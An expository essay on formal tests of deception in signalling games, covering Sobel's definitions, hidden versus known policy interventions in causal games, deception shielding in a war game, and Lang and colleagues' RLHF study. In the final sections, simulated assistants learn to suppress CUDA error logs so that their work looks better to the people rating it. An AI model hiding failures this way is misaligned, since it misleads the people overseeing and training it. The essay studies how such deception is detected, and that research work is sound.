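| Calls every machine "sound" | 0 | 1/4 |

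The squared error measures how much the buyer fails to learn. It is the same for the half-honest seller as for one who is often silent but never says anything false, and it is zero for a seller who always lies.

Some philosophers accept that a lie is no longer deceptive if the observer fully expects it. Davis discusses this using the example of a firefly that enters a new part of the forest and finds a mate there with probability 1/3, a predator of another species with probability 1/6, and nothing otherwise. At first only mates flash, so a flash makes the firefly certain of a mate. Then the predators begin to copy the flash. When their first victims see it, the probability they assign to a predator falls from 1/6 to 0, even though a predator is there. Once the prey species has adapted, a flash means a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3, so a predator's flash now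 raises the probability the firefly assigns to a predator from 1/6 to 1/3. Davis asks whether the flash has stopped being deceptive, and quotes Don Fallis and Peter Lewis, who say such a signal isn't actually misleading.

A reader of the post replied with a case in which right expectations don't have this effect. Suppose that 98% of people always tell the truth, half of them good and half evil, and that the other 2% are evil and lie. You know these figures and ask a stranger whether they are good. If they say yes, the probability that they are good rises from 49% to 49/51, or about 96%. An evil liar who says yes has fooled you almost completely, although you knew how common such liars are. An average over all states can't detect this, because the errors cancel: you trust each of the many good people slightly less than they deserve. Sobel makes the same distinction when he says that a rational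 observer is not deceived "on average" but still makes worse decisions in some states because of what the sender said.

### What accepted meaning settles

One reply to the circularity argument is that the tester can find the truthful policy without looking at beliefs. Sobel's definition of a lie, for example, depends only on accepted meaning. By this definition, the seller with the inverted code lies about every machine, even though a refitted buyer learns as much from him as from the truthful seller. The tester can therefore write down the truthful policy before choosing an observer, which avoids the circularity.

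Someone might object that accepted meaning also comes from use, so the test is still circular. *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”*, another forum post, discusses a strong form of this objection by Manolo Martínez. He treats the sender and receiver as the encoder and decoder of a communication channel, building a code together. Each signal is then just a codeword, and it seems odd to call a single codeword deceptive. A commenter answered that a code usually has many users, most of whom use it in a way that helps anyone who takes the signals at face value. Deceivers stand out because taking their signals at face value works badly.

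Davis reports a related proposal by Brian Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett, who take a signal's meaning from the parts of the interaction in which the sender and receiver both want to communicate. The flash means "mate" because real mates and the fireflies approaching them both gain when it is understood. The predators exploit this meaning but did nothing to create it. Both answers break the circle because they derive a signal's meaning from its use by others, not by the sender under test. They are less convincing when one sender produces most of the messages observers receive, since its habits might then become the accepted meaning. They also don't help with acts like the defender's retreat, for which no wider community has settled a meaning.

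People can understand a message's accepted meaning without believing the message. Blume attributes this point to the economist Joseph Farrell, who assumed a rich shared language in which people understand every message but don't necessarily trust it. A buyer can know what "sound" means in English and still think there is only a 2/3 chance that the machine is sound.

The reply therefore does not remove the flags on true statements or the averages that are always zero, because both calculations already used the truthful policy defined by accepted meaning. The flag on a true "sound" arose because the buyer who heard the word from the actual seller had different information from the buyer who heard it from the truthful seller. If the same buyer, with the same beliefs, hears both sellers, the same word about the same machine always produces the same belief, so the test cannot flag it.

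## Deciding whether the observer knows that the policy was replaced

A tester who replaces the actual seller with an imagined truthful one has to decide whether the buyer knows about the change. After a true "sound", a buyer who still expects half-lies assigns probability 2/3 to the machine being sound, while one who knows about the change assigns probability 1. This is the first choice in building a counterfactual test, because "what the buyer would have believed had the seller been truthful" has two answers until the tester makes it.

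### Causal games

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, introduced a kind of diagram, called a *causal game*, that makes the choice precise. Its nodes are chance events and players' decisions and payoffs, and its arrows run from causes to effects. An arrow into a decision also shows what the player knows when making it. In the machine example, arrows run from the machine's condition to the seller's message and from the message to the buyer's conclusion. No arrow runs directly from the condition to the conclusion, because the buyer can't see the machine.

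Hammond and colleagues then add a node for the rule behind each decision. The rule gives the probability of each choice for anything the player might know. The seller's rule is his policy, and the buyer's rule turns messages into conclusions. A sensible buyer takes the seller's policy into account, so an arrow runs from the seller's rule to the buyer's.

An *intervention* is a change to the game from outside. Players know about a *pre-policy* intervention before they choose their rules, so they can adapt to it. They choose their rules without knowing about a *post-policy* intervention, so they can't adapt even if those rules no longer serve them well. A pre-policy change to the seller's policy therefore also affects the buyer's rule, through the arrow between them. A post-policy change affects only how the seller's messages depend on the machine's condition. The two kinds of intervention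 differ in what the players know when they choose their rules, not in the order in which they move.

The paper's main example is a version of Spence's job market. A worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy one 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. In one equilibrium, half of the hard workers and none of the lazy ones go to university. The firm hires all graduates and four fifths of everyone else, and workers get 4 on average.

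Suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university, whatever their temperament. If the firm knows this, it learns nothing from a degree. It gains 1/2 on average from hiring a random worker, so it hires everyone. Hammond and colleagues calculate that the workers' average payoff is then 5 − (1/2 × 3/2) = 17/4. If nobody tells the firm, it keeps its old rule and rejects a fifth of the workers without degrees. Graduates then average 5 − 3/2 = 7/2 and the others average 4, so the overall average is 15/4. The lottery is the same in both cases, so the difference of 1/2 comes entirely from what the firm knows.

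The effect of a hidden change also depends on what the players expected beforehand. If someone forces a worker to go to university without the firm knowing, the worker's average payoff ranges from −3/2 to 7/2, depending on the equilibrium. The lowest payoff comes from an equilibrium in which nobody goes to university. The firm then doesn't expect to see a degree, and may reject an applicant who has one.

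Forcing a worker to study is also different from observing that a worker has studied. In the equilibrium where half of the hard workers go to university, the average is 4 among workers who choose to go, because all of them are hard-working, and 7/2 among workers who are secretly forced to go.

A tester who has only records of the actual seller faces the same problem. The tester can't just look at what buyers believed when the seller told the truth, because those sales include too many sound machines. Out of 100 machines, the seller tells the truth about all 50 sound ones but only 25 of the 50 faulty ones, so two thirds of the machines in those sales are sound. The buyers in those sales assign an average probability of 7/9 to the machine's true condition. If a truthful seller secretly took over all 100 sales, the average would be 5/6.

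### Who can adapt to a change

Hammond and colleagues' interventions are visible either to every player or to none. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, extended the theory to changes that only some players see. For example, the worker may have another job offer that the firm doesn't know about, while the firm has an undisclosed hiring quota. Mishra and colleagues prove that one can always order such changes so that each player chooses a policy when the game matches what that player believes it to be. To find the outcome, one solves the game at each stage, fixes the policies of the players who will learn of no further changes, and then makes the next changes.

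In one of their examples, a leader chooses top or bottom and a follower chooses left or right. The leader's payoff comes first in each pair:

| | Follower chooses left | Follower chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader chooses bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

The leader does better with top whatever the follower does, so the follower expects top and chooses left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to bottom and the follower knows this, the follower chooses right and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to bottom in secret, the follower still chooses left, and the leader gets 1 according to these payoffs, although the paper's text gives 2.

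In a deception test with several observers, the tester may need a separate assumption about what each observer knows. For example, two buyers might hear the same truthful seller when only one of them knows that he has replaced the previous seller. A buyer can also believe in a replacement that never happened. If a buyer wrongly thinks the actual seller has become truthful, and that seller says a faulty machine is sound, the buyer will be certain that it is.

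*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) explains the distinction for repeated games, using the example of a mouse that looks for cheese on an icy floor. The cheese is usually on the right. The mouse can learn to go left if someone moves the cheese to the left in every trial, but it cannot adapt if someone moves the cheese in a single trial after its habits have formed. Similarly, a tester can study a hidden replacement by changing one message in one sale. To study a known replacement, the tester can tell buyers about the new policy, or change the policy in every sale and wait for buyers to adjust.

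Kenton and colleagues point out that most agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for successful behaviour, would change their policy only if retrained. If a test uses such an agent as the observer, replacing the sender's policy won't change how the observer interprets messages unless the tester also retrains the observer.

A tester also can't assume that a statistical model of how buyers react to the actual seller shows how they would react to a seller they knew to be truthful. A simulation in *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) illustrates the problem. A regulator changes a quarter of the links between 20 players. Solving the game again with the new links gives exact predictions, while a learned model of the players' responses makes errors. The comparison is uneven, as the paper acknowledges, because only the first method receives the new links.

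### Judging an act and judging a policy

A tester can therefore replace the seller's policy with the truthful one in two ways. After a *hidden replacement*, the buyer keeps the same expectations as before. After a *known replacement*, the buyer expects the truth. The last three columns of this table give the probability that the buyer puts on the machine's true condition:

| What the actual seller says | Machines out of 100 | With the actual seller | After a hidden replacement | After a known replacement |
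|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sound" of a sound machine | 50 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| "Sound" of a faulty machine | 25 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| "Faulty" of a faulty machine | 25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the observer doesn't know that the policy was replaced, the test flags only the 25 lies. If the observer does know, the test also flags the 50 true statements about sound machines, as it did with the refitted observer.

A hidden replacement is better suited to judging a single act. When the seller decides what to say about one machine, the buyer already has expectations, so the seller can only choose among the beliefs his words would produce in that buyer. The effect of his choice is the difference between what the buyer believes after hearing his word and what the same buyer would have believed after hearing the truthful one.

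The seller is often to blame for the buyer's distrust, which could be a reason for the test to count it against him. But a buyer may also distrust him because of what other sellers have done. Suppose a seller has always been truthful, but his buyer wrongly expects half-lies. A test that assumes the buyer knows the policy was replaced would flag this seller for every sound machine, even though his policy is already the truthful one.

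A known replacement is better suited to judging a policy. Suppose a company is deciding whether to replace the actual seller with one it can certify as truthful. It needs to know what customers would believe after hearing about the change. With the actual seller, customers assign the true condition an average probability of 2/3. A hidden replacement would raise this to 5/6, and a known replacement would raise it to 1. Half of the improvement would come from removing the lies and half from removing the distrust, so considering only a hidden replacement would understate the benefit.

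The proportions depend on the measure of accuracy. The average squared error falls from 1/6 to 1/18 after a hidden replacement and to 0 after a known one. By this measure, two thirds of the improvement comes from removing the lies.

If the observer knows that the policy was replaced, the tester also has to decide who else would adapt. Hammond and colleagues discuss two approaches. The simpler one is to recompute every player's rule. The other is to recompute only the rules that the change could affect. Suppose the buyer also consults a mechanic, who inspects every machine in the same way whoever is selling it. If the tester recomputes every rule and the game has several equilibria, the mechanic's rule might change for reasons unrelated to the seller's honesty. Keeping the mechanic's rule avoids this. Hammond and colleagues mostly use the simpler approach, but they note that it can discard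 information about how the players actually behave.

### The war game

An early experiment on deceptive agents hid the policy's replacement from the observer. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* tested its methods on a game in which a strong or weak defender can defend or retreat. The defender is strong with probability 0.9. It gets 2 if the opponent doesn't attack, and another 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. The opponent gets 1 for attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. In equilibrium, the opponent attacks only after a retreat, so a weak defender gets 2 by defending as a bluff and 1 by retreating honestly.

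Their check for deception compares a policy with a reference policy in every possible state. It classifies the policy as deceptive if there is any state in which three conditions hold:

- The defender intentionally causes the opponent's decision.
- The opponent has a false belief.
- The defender doesn't hold that belief itself.

The paper defines belief by behaviour. The opponent believes the defender is strong if the opponent acts as it would after seeing that the defender was strong, and would have acted differently after seeing that the defender was weak.

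The researchers used this check for *shielding*, which means monitoring an agent and blocking unsafe policies. Training starts with a reference policy known to be safe. The program calculates the best policy against the opponent. If that policy passes the check, the program adopts it and uses it as the reference for the next check.

They compared shielding with *path-specific objectives*, a method that removes the agent's influence on the other player during training. In the war game, the defender then learns only from its preference for defending or retreating, and so learns the honest policy. The researchers also tried a second game, in which a sender sees a number from 0 to 2 and reports a number to an observer, who bets on the true one. The sender gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it could gain more from a particular wrong bet. The results were:

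| Training method | War game | Reporting game |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Deceptive, with the highest reward | Deceptive, with the highest reward |
| Path-specific objectives | Not deceptive, with the best honest reward | Not deceptive, with a lower reward |
| Shielding | Not deceptive, with the best honest reward | Not deceptive, with the best honest reward |

In the reporting game, the sender can earn a reward only by influencing the observer's bet. Path-specific objectives did worse there because they removed that influence, which left the sender with nothing to learn from.

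In both games, the researchers kept the other player's policy fixed at its equilibrium policy. In the war game, the honest defender therefore faced an opponent that still expected weak defenders to bluff. The researchers justified the fixed policy on the grounds that opportunities to gain from deception are rare in these games, so the other player does best to believe the signal anyway. They listed the fixed policy and the single round of play as simplifying assumptions, and called the work a proof of concept. They also warned that checking every state might be impractical in larger games and that shielding needs a safe policy to start from.

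### When the opponent's expectations matter

With the paper's numbers, the opponent acts the same way whether or not it knows that the policy was replaced. If it doesn't know, it expects bluffing, and when it sees the defender defend, it assigns probability 0.9 to the defender being strong. If it knows, it expects honesty and assigns probability 1. In both cases, it attacks after a retreat but not after a defense. However, a defender following the bluffing policy never retreats, so for an opponent that expects bluffing, the response to a retreat is an assumption of the equilibrium.

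The observer in the reporting game also acts the same way in both cases. It should bet on the reported number as long as it expects the sender to misreport less than half the time.

The result changes if most defenders are weak. Suppose a defender is strong with probability 0.4. If every weak defender bluffed, the opponent would attack anyone who defended, and weak defenders would do better by retreating. Instead, there is an equilibrium in which strong defenders always defend and weak ones defend 2/3 of the time. Out of 100 defenders, 40 strong ones and 40 weak ones defend. When a defender defends, the opponent believes it is strong with probability 1/2, so the opponent does equally well by attacking or holding back, and it attacks half the time. A weak defender gets 2 × 1/2 = 1 on average by bluffing, the same as by retreating.

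Replacing the defender's policy with the honest one gives these results:

| | Hidden replacement | Known replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's belief that a defender who defends is strong | 1/2 | 1 |
| Chance that the opponent attacks a strong defender | 1/2 | 0 |
| Strong defender's average payoff | 2 | 3 |
| Weak defender's payoff | 1 | 1 |
| Average payoff over all defenders | 1.4 | 1.8 |

After a hidden replacement, an honest strong defender still faces an attack half the time, because the opponent thinks it may be bluffing. The defender's average payoff is 1.4, the same as in the original equilibrium, so it gains nothing by secretly becoming honest. It gains 0.4 if the opponent knows about the change, just as the leader in Mishra and colleagues' example gains from committing to bottom only if the follower knows. The commitment also has to be binding, because a weak defender facing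 a trusting opponent would get 2 by defending and only 1 by retreating.

With these numbers, a belief-based test's result for strong defenders depends on whether the opponent knows that the policy was replaced. If the replacement is hidden, the test clears a strong defender who defends, because the honest act would have been the same and would have left the opponent with the same belief. If the replacement is known, the test flags that defender, because the opponent's belief that it is strong is 1/2 lower than the reference. The test flags weak defenders who bluff in both cases.

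The behavioural definition of belief also becomes harder to apply. An opponent that attacks half the time sometimes acts as though a bluffing defender is strong and sometimes as though it is weak. The same bluff would therefore seem to create a false belief only when the opponent didn't attack, even though the opponent always assigns probability 1/2 to the defender being strong. The original game avoids this problem because the opponent never attacks a defender who defends.

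### When the observer already expects the reference policy

The choice between a hidden and a known replacement doesn't matter if the observer already expects the reference policy. *Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2019) studies a supervisor who gives an agent a reference policy and expects the agent to follow it. The agent may have a different task and follow a different policy. To avoid detection, it tries to keep what the supervisor sees statistically close to what the reference policy would produce.

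Suppose the machine seller's employer similarly instructs him to tell the truth and publishes the instruction, and buyers expect him to follow it. They interpret his words the same way whether or not he follows the instruction, so the test clears all his true statements and flags all his lies. The lies also harm these buyers more than they harmed the suspicious buyers, because these buyers believe them completely.

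This works only if observers expect the agent to follow the policy. But the supervisor in Karabag and colleagues' model watches for deviations, and a buyer who has read the employer's instruction may still doubt that the seller obeys it. The policy this supervisor issues may also not be truthful, because the supervisor chooses it to get a task done and to make deviations easy to detect, and neither goal requires the agent's acts to reveal what the agent knows.

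## Holding the observer at the beliefs it has now

The simplest way to give the actual seller and the truthful seller the same buyer is to record what the buyer now concludes from each word and use those conclusions for both sellers. A buyer who expects half-lies assigns a probability of 2/3 that the machine is sound after hearing "sound", and 0 after hearing "faulty". The tester never recalculates these probabilities, so this buyer is a *fixed observer*.

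Sobel uses such a list to compare individual messages, without any reference policy. Lang and colleagues use a list of this kind to compare whole policies, and they keep a reference policy, though not a truthful one.

### Comparing a message with the alternatives

Sobel writes μ(θ | m) for the probability that the observer puts on state θ after message m. A message m is *deceptive* in the true state θ if the sender could have sent some other message n, with μ(θ | n) greater than 0, such that

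μ(· | m) = p · μ(· | n) + (1 − p) · ρ

The dot stands for the whole set of probabilities, one for each state. The number p is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a belief that assigns zero probability to the true state. So m is deceptive if the belief it produces is a mixture of the belief n would have produced and one that is entirely wrong.

Suppose the machine is faulty and the seller says "sound". If the seller had said "faulty" instead, the buyer would have been certain of the truth. The wrong belief ρ has to be certainty that the machine is sound. Mixing these two beliefs with p = 1/3 gives a probability of 2/3 on sound and 1/3 on faulty. This is what the buyer believes after hearing "sound", so the lie is deceptive.

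If the machine is sound and the seller says so, the only alternative is again "faulty". Hearing that would have led the buyer to give the truth a probability of 0, so it doesn't qualify as n, and the true statement is not deceptive. Saying "faulty" when the machine is faulty isn't deceptive either, since the buyer ends up certain of the truth. Out of 100 machines, only the 25 lies meet the definition, and the test with a hidden replacement gave the same result. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, whom Sobel quotes, hold that a belief is false only if it conflicts with the policies actually played, so on their view the half-honest seller doesn't deceive a buyer who expects the seller to be half-honest.

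With two states, a message is deceptive whenever another message would have left the observer with a higher probability on the truth. With three or more, the definition is harder to meet. Sobel shows that the step from n to m must shrink the probability of the true state by at least as large a factor as it shrinks any other. Suppose a machine can be sound, worn or broken, this one is worn, and the buyer's fixed beliefs are these:

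| What the seller says | Sound | Worn | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fair" | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| "Good" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "Running" | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

Saying "good" instead of "fair" halves the probability that the machine is worn but lowers the probability that it is broken by only a third, so "good" is deceptive. Saying "running" also lowers the probability that it is worn, from 0.4 to 0.3, but it correctly rules out a broken machine, and Sobel's definition doesn't count it as deceptive. A tester who looked only at the probability of the true state would flag both statements.

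Sobel calls a deceptive message *strongly deceptive* if another message would have raised the observer's probability for the true state without changing the relative probabilities of the false states. "Good" leaves sound three times as likely as broken. For it to be strongly deceptive, another word would have to raise the probability of worn and keep that ratio, for example by producing a belief of 0.45 for sound, 0.4 for worn and 0.15 for broken. No word in the table does this, so "good" is not strongly deceptive. With only two states, there is only one false state, so every deceptive message is also strongly deceptive.

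Strong deception, the narrower category, is more closely linked to harm. Sobel proves that if a strongly deceptive message changes what a sensible observer does, it leaves the observer worse off in the true state, whatever the observer wants. He defines harm separately, calling a message *damaging* if another message would have led the observer to a better result.

Deception and damage can differ once the buyer has to pay. Suppose the price is 50 and a faulty machine is worthless. If a sound machine is worth 90, a buyer who hears "sound" expects the machine to be worth 60, buys it, and loses 50 if the seller lied. If a sound machine is worth 70, the buyer expects it to be worth only about 47 and doesn't buy. The lie is deceptive in both cases but does damage only in the first. The United States Federal Trade Commission's 1983 guidelines call a practice deceptive only if it has a material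 effect on the consumer, which is closer to Sobel's definition of damage than to his definition of deception.

### The prior as a rival standard

One could instead compare each message with what the observer believed before hearing anything. Sobel objects that a message could then count as deceptive even though it had no influence on the observer, and that a sender might have no way to avoid deceiving.

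Both problems arise when a buyer becomes 80% confident that the machine is sound as soon as any seller starts talking, whatever the seller says. If the machine is faulty, anything the seller says leaves the buyer further from the truth than the prior of 1/2 did. By the rival standard, the seller therefore deceives the buyer whatever he says, but by Sobel's definition he never does, because nothing else he could have said would have left the buyer closer to the truth.

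A test that compares the observer's beliefs with its prior allows more partial truths than Sobel's definition does. Suppose a seller says that a faulty machine "needs some work", which raises the buyer's probability of a fault from 1/2 to 3/4, when "faulty" would have raised it to 1. The seller passes the comparison with the prior because the buyer is now closer to the truth, but the remark is deceptive under Sobel's definition. Silence is also deceptive under that definition if a plain statement would have brought the observer closer to the truth, so a tester who wants to let an agent keep some things confidential has to make an exception for them.

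### Avoiding deception by lying

Sobel proves that when the number of possible messages is finite, the sender always has a policy that isn't deceptive, whatever the observer believes. The sender can follow such a policy by choosing, in each state, the message that leads the observer to assign the highest probability to the true state. Diluting a belief with ρ always lowers the probability of the true state, so the belief after this message can't be a diluted version of the belief after any other message.

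This is the same least misleading policy that led to circular calculations when the tester refitted the observer to it. Sobel avoids the circularity by finding the policy without changing μ afterward.

Two of his other results follow from the definition. No message is deceptive if the observer's beliefs are the same after every message, or if the equilibrium is *separating*, meaning that the sender sends a different message in every state and the observer can tell the states apart. Under this definition, then, a liar does not deceive a buyer who never listens, and a liar using the inverted code does not deceive a buyer who knows the code.

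However, the least misleading policy doesn't have to be truthful. If the buyer believes the opposite of whatever the seller says, a seller who tells the truth about every machine deceives the buyer every time, and can avoid this only by lying. Calling this deception seems right for Augustine's enemy, who told the truth in order to mislead, but wrong for an honest seller who doesn't know how the buyer interprets him.

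This honest seller is not deceptive under Sobel's definition, because μ stands for the beliefs that the sender expects the observer to form. Sobel notes that an intention to deceive and success in deceiving may then not occur together. A tester who can't find out what an agent expects may use the observer's real beliefs instead, but the test then measures the agent's effect on the observer rather than the agent's intent. Training an agent to pass that test would reward it for saying whatever corrects the observer's mistakes, even if it is false. If readers of references discount every compliment by one grade, such an agent would learn to inflate every reference by one grade.

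### When a message is never sent

Sobel's definition compares a message with messages that the sender did not send, so it needs the observer's beliefs after those too. Suppose a seller calls every machine sound, and the buyer knows this. After "sound", the buyer gives the machine a probability of 1/2. "Faulty" is an unreached message. Let x be the probability that the buyer would put on sound after hearing it. The results are:

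| Value of x | "Sound" of a faulty machine | "Sound" of a sound machine |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1/2 | Deceptive | Not deceptive |
| Exactly 1/2 | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |
| More than 1/2 | Not deceptive | Deceptive |

The seller behaves the same way in all three rows, and so does the buyer. No record of their dealings, however long, could show which row is correct, because the seller has never said "faulty". In the last row, the seller deceives the buyer by telling the truth, because the buyer would have taken "faulty" as a sign of quality.

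If the tester gave "faulty" its accepted meaning, x would be close to 0 and the lies would be deceptive, but the tester would then be relying on a belief that the buyer isn't known to have.

Crawford and Sobel's engineer and treasurer have the same problem. The engineer reports "small" for anything under 3 million and "large" for anything over it. The treasurer spends 1.5 million after "small" and 6.5 million after "large". Suppose the engineer could also report "tiny" but never does. If the treasurer would treat "tiny" as another way of saying "small", the engineer doesn't deceive anyone by saying "small".

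Now suppose the treasurer would take "tiny" to mean that the right sum is under 0.8 million, and would spend 0.4 million. The engineer always wants a million more than the right sum. Even if the project needs nothing, the engineer wants 1 million, which is closer to 1.5 million than to 0.4 million, so the engineer still never says "tiny". But "small" is now deceptive for every project that needs less than 0.8 million, because "tiny" would have given the treasurer a narrower range that still contained the truth. The reports and the spending are the same as before. Sobel proves that any equilibrium pattern of reports and spending in this kind of model can also arise without deception, if the observer interprets unused messages suitably.

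A fixed list of beliefs can fill the gap even if the beliefs are mistaken. Sobel discusses a model by Ettinger and Jehiel in which two people play the same game twice. Half of the first players always play "up". The other half are rational, and in equilibrium they also open with "up" so that their opponent will expect "up" again in the second round. The opponent doesn't distinguish between a player's first and second moves, so they think rational players open with "up" only half the time. After seeing "up", the opponent calculates a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3 that the player always plays "up".

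The correct figure is 1/2, since everyone opens with "up". Under Sobel's definition, a rational player who opens with "up" deceives the opponent, because the opponent would have taken "down" as proof of a rational player. If a tester refitted the opponent's beliefs to the players' actual policies, Bayes' rule wouldn't define a belief after "down" to compare with the belief after "up", because nobody plays "down".

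### Taking the beliefs from a population

The missing beliefs could also come from the way other senders use the same message. McWhirter's *Deception and Formal Models of Communication* proposes a definition of deceptive behaviour for evolutionary questions. Unlike earlier definitions, it explicitly takes account of the population where the potentially deceptive exchanges take place. *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication* (2016) is a journal article that presents the same idea.

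A tester could apply this idea to the machine market by fixing the buyer's beliefs at what each word usually indicates there. Suppose sellers as a whole call one in five faulty machines "sound". The buyer's probability that a machine is sound is then 1 / (1 + 1/5) = 5/6 after hearing "sound" and 0 after hearing "faulty". The test now gives a definite result for the seller who calls every machine sound. When he lies about a faulty machine, the buyer assigns a probability of 1/6 to its being faulty, compared with 1 if he had admitted it.

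These are the beliefs of a buyer who doesn't know which seller is speaking. A regular customer of this seller would have learned to ignore him, so the market-wide figures would overstate how much his lies mislead that customer. The tester also has to choose which population of sellers the buyer has in mind. If sellers in one town lie about half of their faulty machines, a buyer who thinks of the town gives a machine described as "sound" a 2/3 chance of being sound, while one who thinks of the whole market gives it 5/6. In a market where nobody admits a fault, "faulty" is still an unreached message.

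### People who see only part of what an assistant did

Lang and colleagues study *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a way of training AI systems in which people compare pairs of the system's attempts at a task and training makes the system produce more of what they prefer. The people may see only part of each attempt, such as a log file. Lang and colleagues represent a person's beliefs as a table B, which lists how likely the person thinks each course of events is, given each thing the person might see. A log entry plays the role of a message. The table does not change when the system's policy changes.

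Let G(s) be the true value to the person of a course of events s, and G_obs(s) the value that the person expects after seeing whatever part of s is visible. The *overestimation error* is

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

The overestimation error is zero if the person gets the value right or underrates it. Averaging over everything that a policy π might lead to gives the policy's true value J(π), its apparent value J_obs(π) and its average overestimation error. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if its average overestimation error and its apparent value are both higher than the reference policy's. Requiring a higher apparent value limits the definition to errors that make the policy look better, and so help it in training.

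The opposite fault is *overjustification*, where a policy reduces the person's underestimation but has a lower true value than the reference. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving they did last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Their reference policy is the one with the highest true value. They prove that if training on partial views produces a policy that has lower true value than the reference policy but looks better to the person, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

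### Hidden error messages

In their first example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. It can stop after the driver, try CUDA with normal logging, or try CUDA with a command that suppresses error messages. The driver is worth 1 to the person and CUDA another 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, plus a further r if the assistant hides the failure.

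If the log mentions the driver but not CUDA, either the assistant stopped, or it tried and hid the failure. The person gives the second explanation a probability of p_hide. Suppose that r is 1, that CUDA installs successfully half the time, and that p_hide is 1/2. A silent log then has an expected value of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−5) = −2, while a visible failure is worth −4. The formulas give these averages:

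| Assistant's policy | True value | Apparent value | Average overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Try CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

Normal logging has the highest true value, but training selects the policy with the highest apparent value, which is hiding errors. That policy shows deceptive inflation because its apparent value and overestimation error are both higher than those of normal logging. In general, hiding errors has a higher apparent value than logging them whenever p_hide is less than 5 / (5 + r), which is 5/6 here.

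p_hide is an expectation about the assistant's policy, although it appears in a table of beliefs about events. It would be 0 if the person knew that the assistant always stopped after the driver, and 1 if they knew that it always tried CUDA and hid any errors. A value of 1/2 would be correct for an assistant that stops one time in three and tries CUDA with hidden errors the other two times, because half of those attempts succeed and leave a message in the log. A person who expects this kind of assistant is in the same position as the buyer who expects half-lies.

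Lang and colleagues say the person could arrive at the table by starting with a probability for each policy the assistant might have and updating by Bayes' rule. But their main results allow any table whose probabilities add up to 1.

### What the simulated assistants learned

Lang and colleagues trained small simulated systems on this task and on a second one, in which the assistant installs the programming language Python and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Normal logging shows only failures, so if NumPy doesn't appear in the log, either the installation worked or the assistant never tried it. In that case, the person believes with probability p_default that it worked. The assistant can also produce a long log that proves the installation worked, but the person would prefer not to read it.

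They compared two ways of learning from the same feedback. One assumed that the person saw everything, and the other accounted for the correct table B. The extra penalty r for a hidden error or an unwanted long log was 1 throughout.

| Task | Chance that installation works | Belief after a silent log | Learning that ignores B | Learning that uses B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 0.5 | p_hide = 0.5 | Hides errors: deceptive inflation | Hides errors: deceptive inflation |
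| CUDA | 0.1 | p_hide = 0.9 | Tries with normal logging: overjustification | Stops after the driver: best policy |
| NumPy | 0.5 | p_default = 0.9 | Stops after Python: both faults | Tries with normal logging: best policy |
| NumPy | 0.5 | p_default = 0.1 | Tries with the long log: overjustification | Tries with normal logging: best policy |

The two NumPy rows differ only in what the person believes, so the change in the assistant's behaviour comes from that belief. The two CUDA rows differ in both the chance of success and p_hide, so on their own they don't show which one caused the change.

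The formulas can separate them. If CUDA installs half the time and p_hide is 0.9, the assistant should use normal logging, which is the best policy. If CUDA installs one time in ten and p_hide is 0.5, the assistant should hide errors. This is deceptive inflation, because the best policy is then to stop. More suspicion prevents hiding at either chance of success. But when the installation is likely to fail, more suspicion leads the assistant to attempt it with normal logging when it would be better to stop, because stopping would look too much like a hidden failure.

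Knowing B didn't help in the first row, because the feedback was ambiguous. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant used the command that hides errors, so the person's choices can't show that the person dislikes the command. The same ambiguity affected the second row, and Lang and colleagues attribute the good result there to luck.

The experiments test the theory more than they test people, because the person was a simulation with a known table, the learning systems were given the exact probability of each choice, and each task could unfold in only a few ways. For each row, all ten training runs gave the same policy. When Lang and colleagues varied r and p_hide in the CUDA task, learning that ignored B switched from hiding to logging exactly where the formula predicted. In the NumPy task, four of the runs didn't match the prediction. Lang and colleagues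 present the improvement from using B as a proof of concept.

### The best policy as a reference

Lang and colleagues use the best policy as the reference, and in these examples that policy is honest because hiding an error makes things worse for the person. If deception has no effect on the true value, a deceptive policy can be just as good as an honest one. Suppose a sound machine is worth 1 and a faulty one 0, and the machine seller's policy affects only what he says. Half of the machines are sound whatever he tells the buyer, so every policy has a true value of 1/2. The truthful seller, the half-honest seller and the seller who calls everything sound are equally good, so any of them could serve as the reference.

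The choice matters, as one can see by keeping the buyer's beliefs fixed at 2/3 after "sound" and 0 after "faulty":

| Seller | Apparent value | Average overestimation |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 1/3 | 0 |
| Half-honest | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Calls everything sound | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The half-honest seller shows deceptive inflation relative to the truthful seller, but not relative to the seller who calls everything sound, because both of his numbers are lower than that seller's. The same kind of tie occurs in the CUDA task if r is 0, because the person then doesn't mind hidden errors, and hiding them is as good as logging them.

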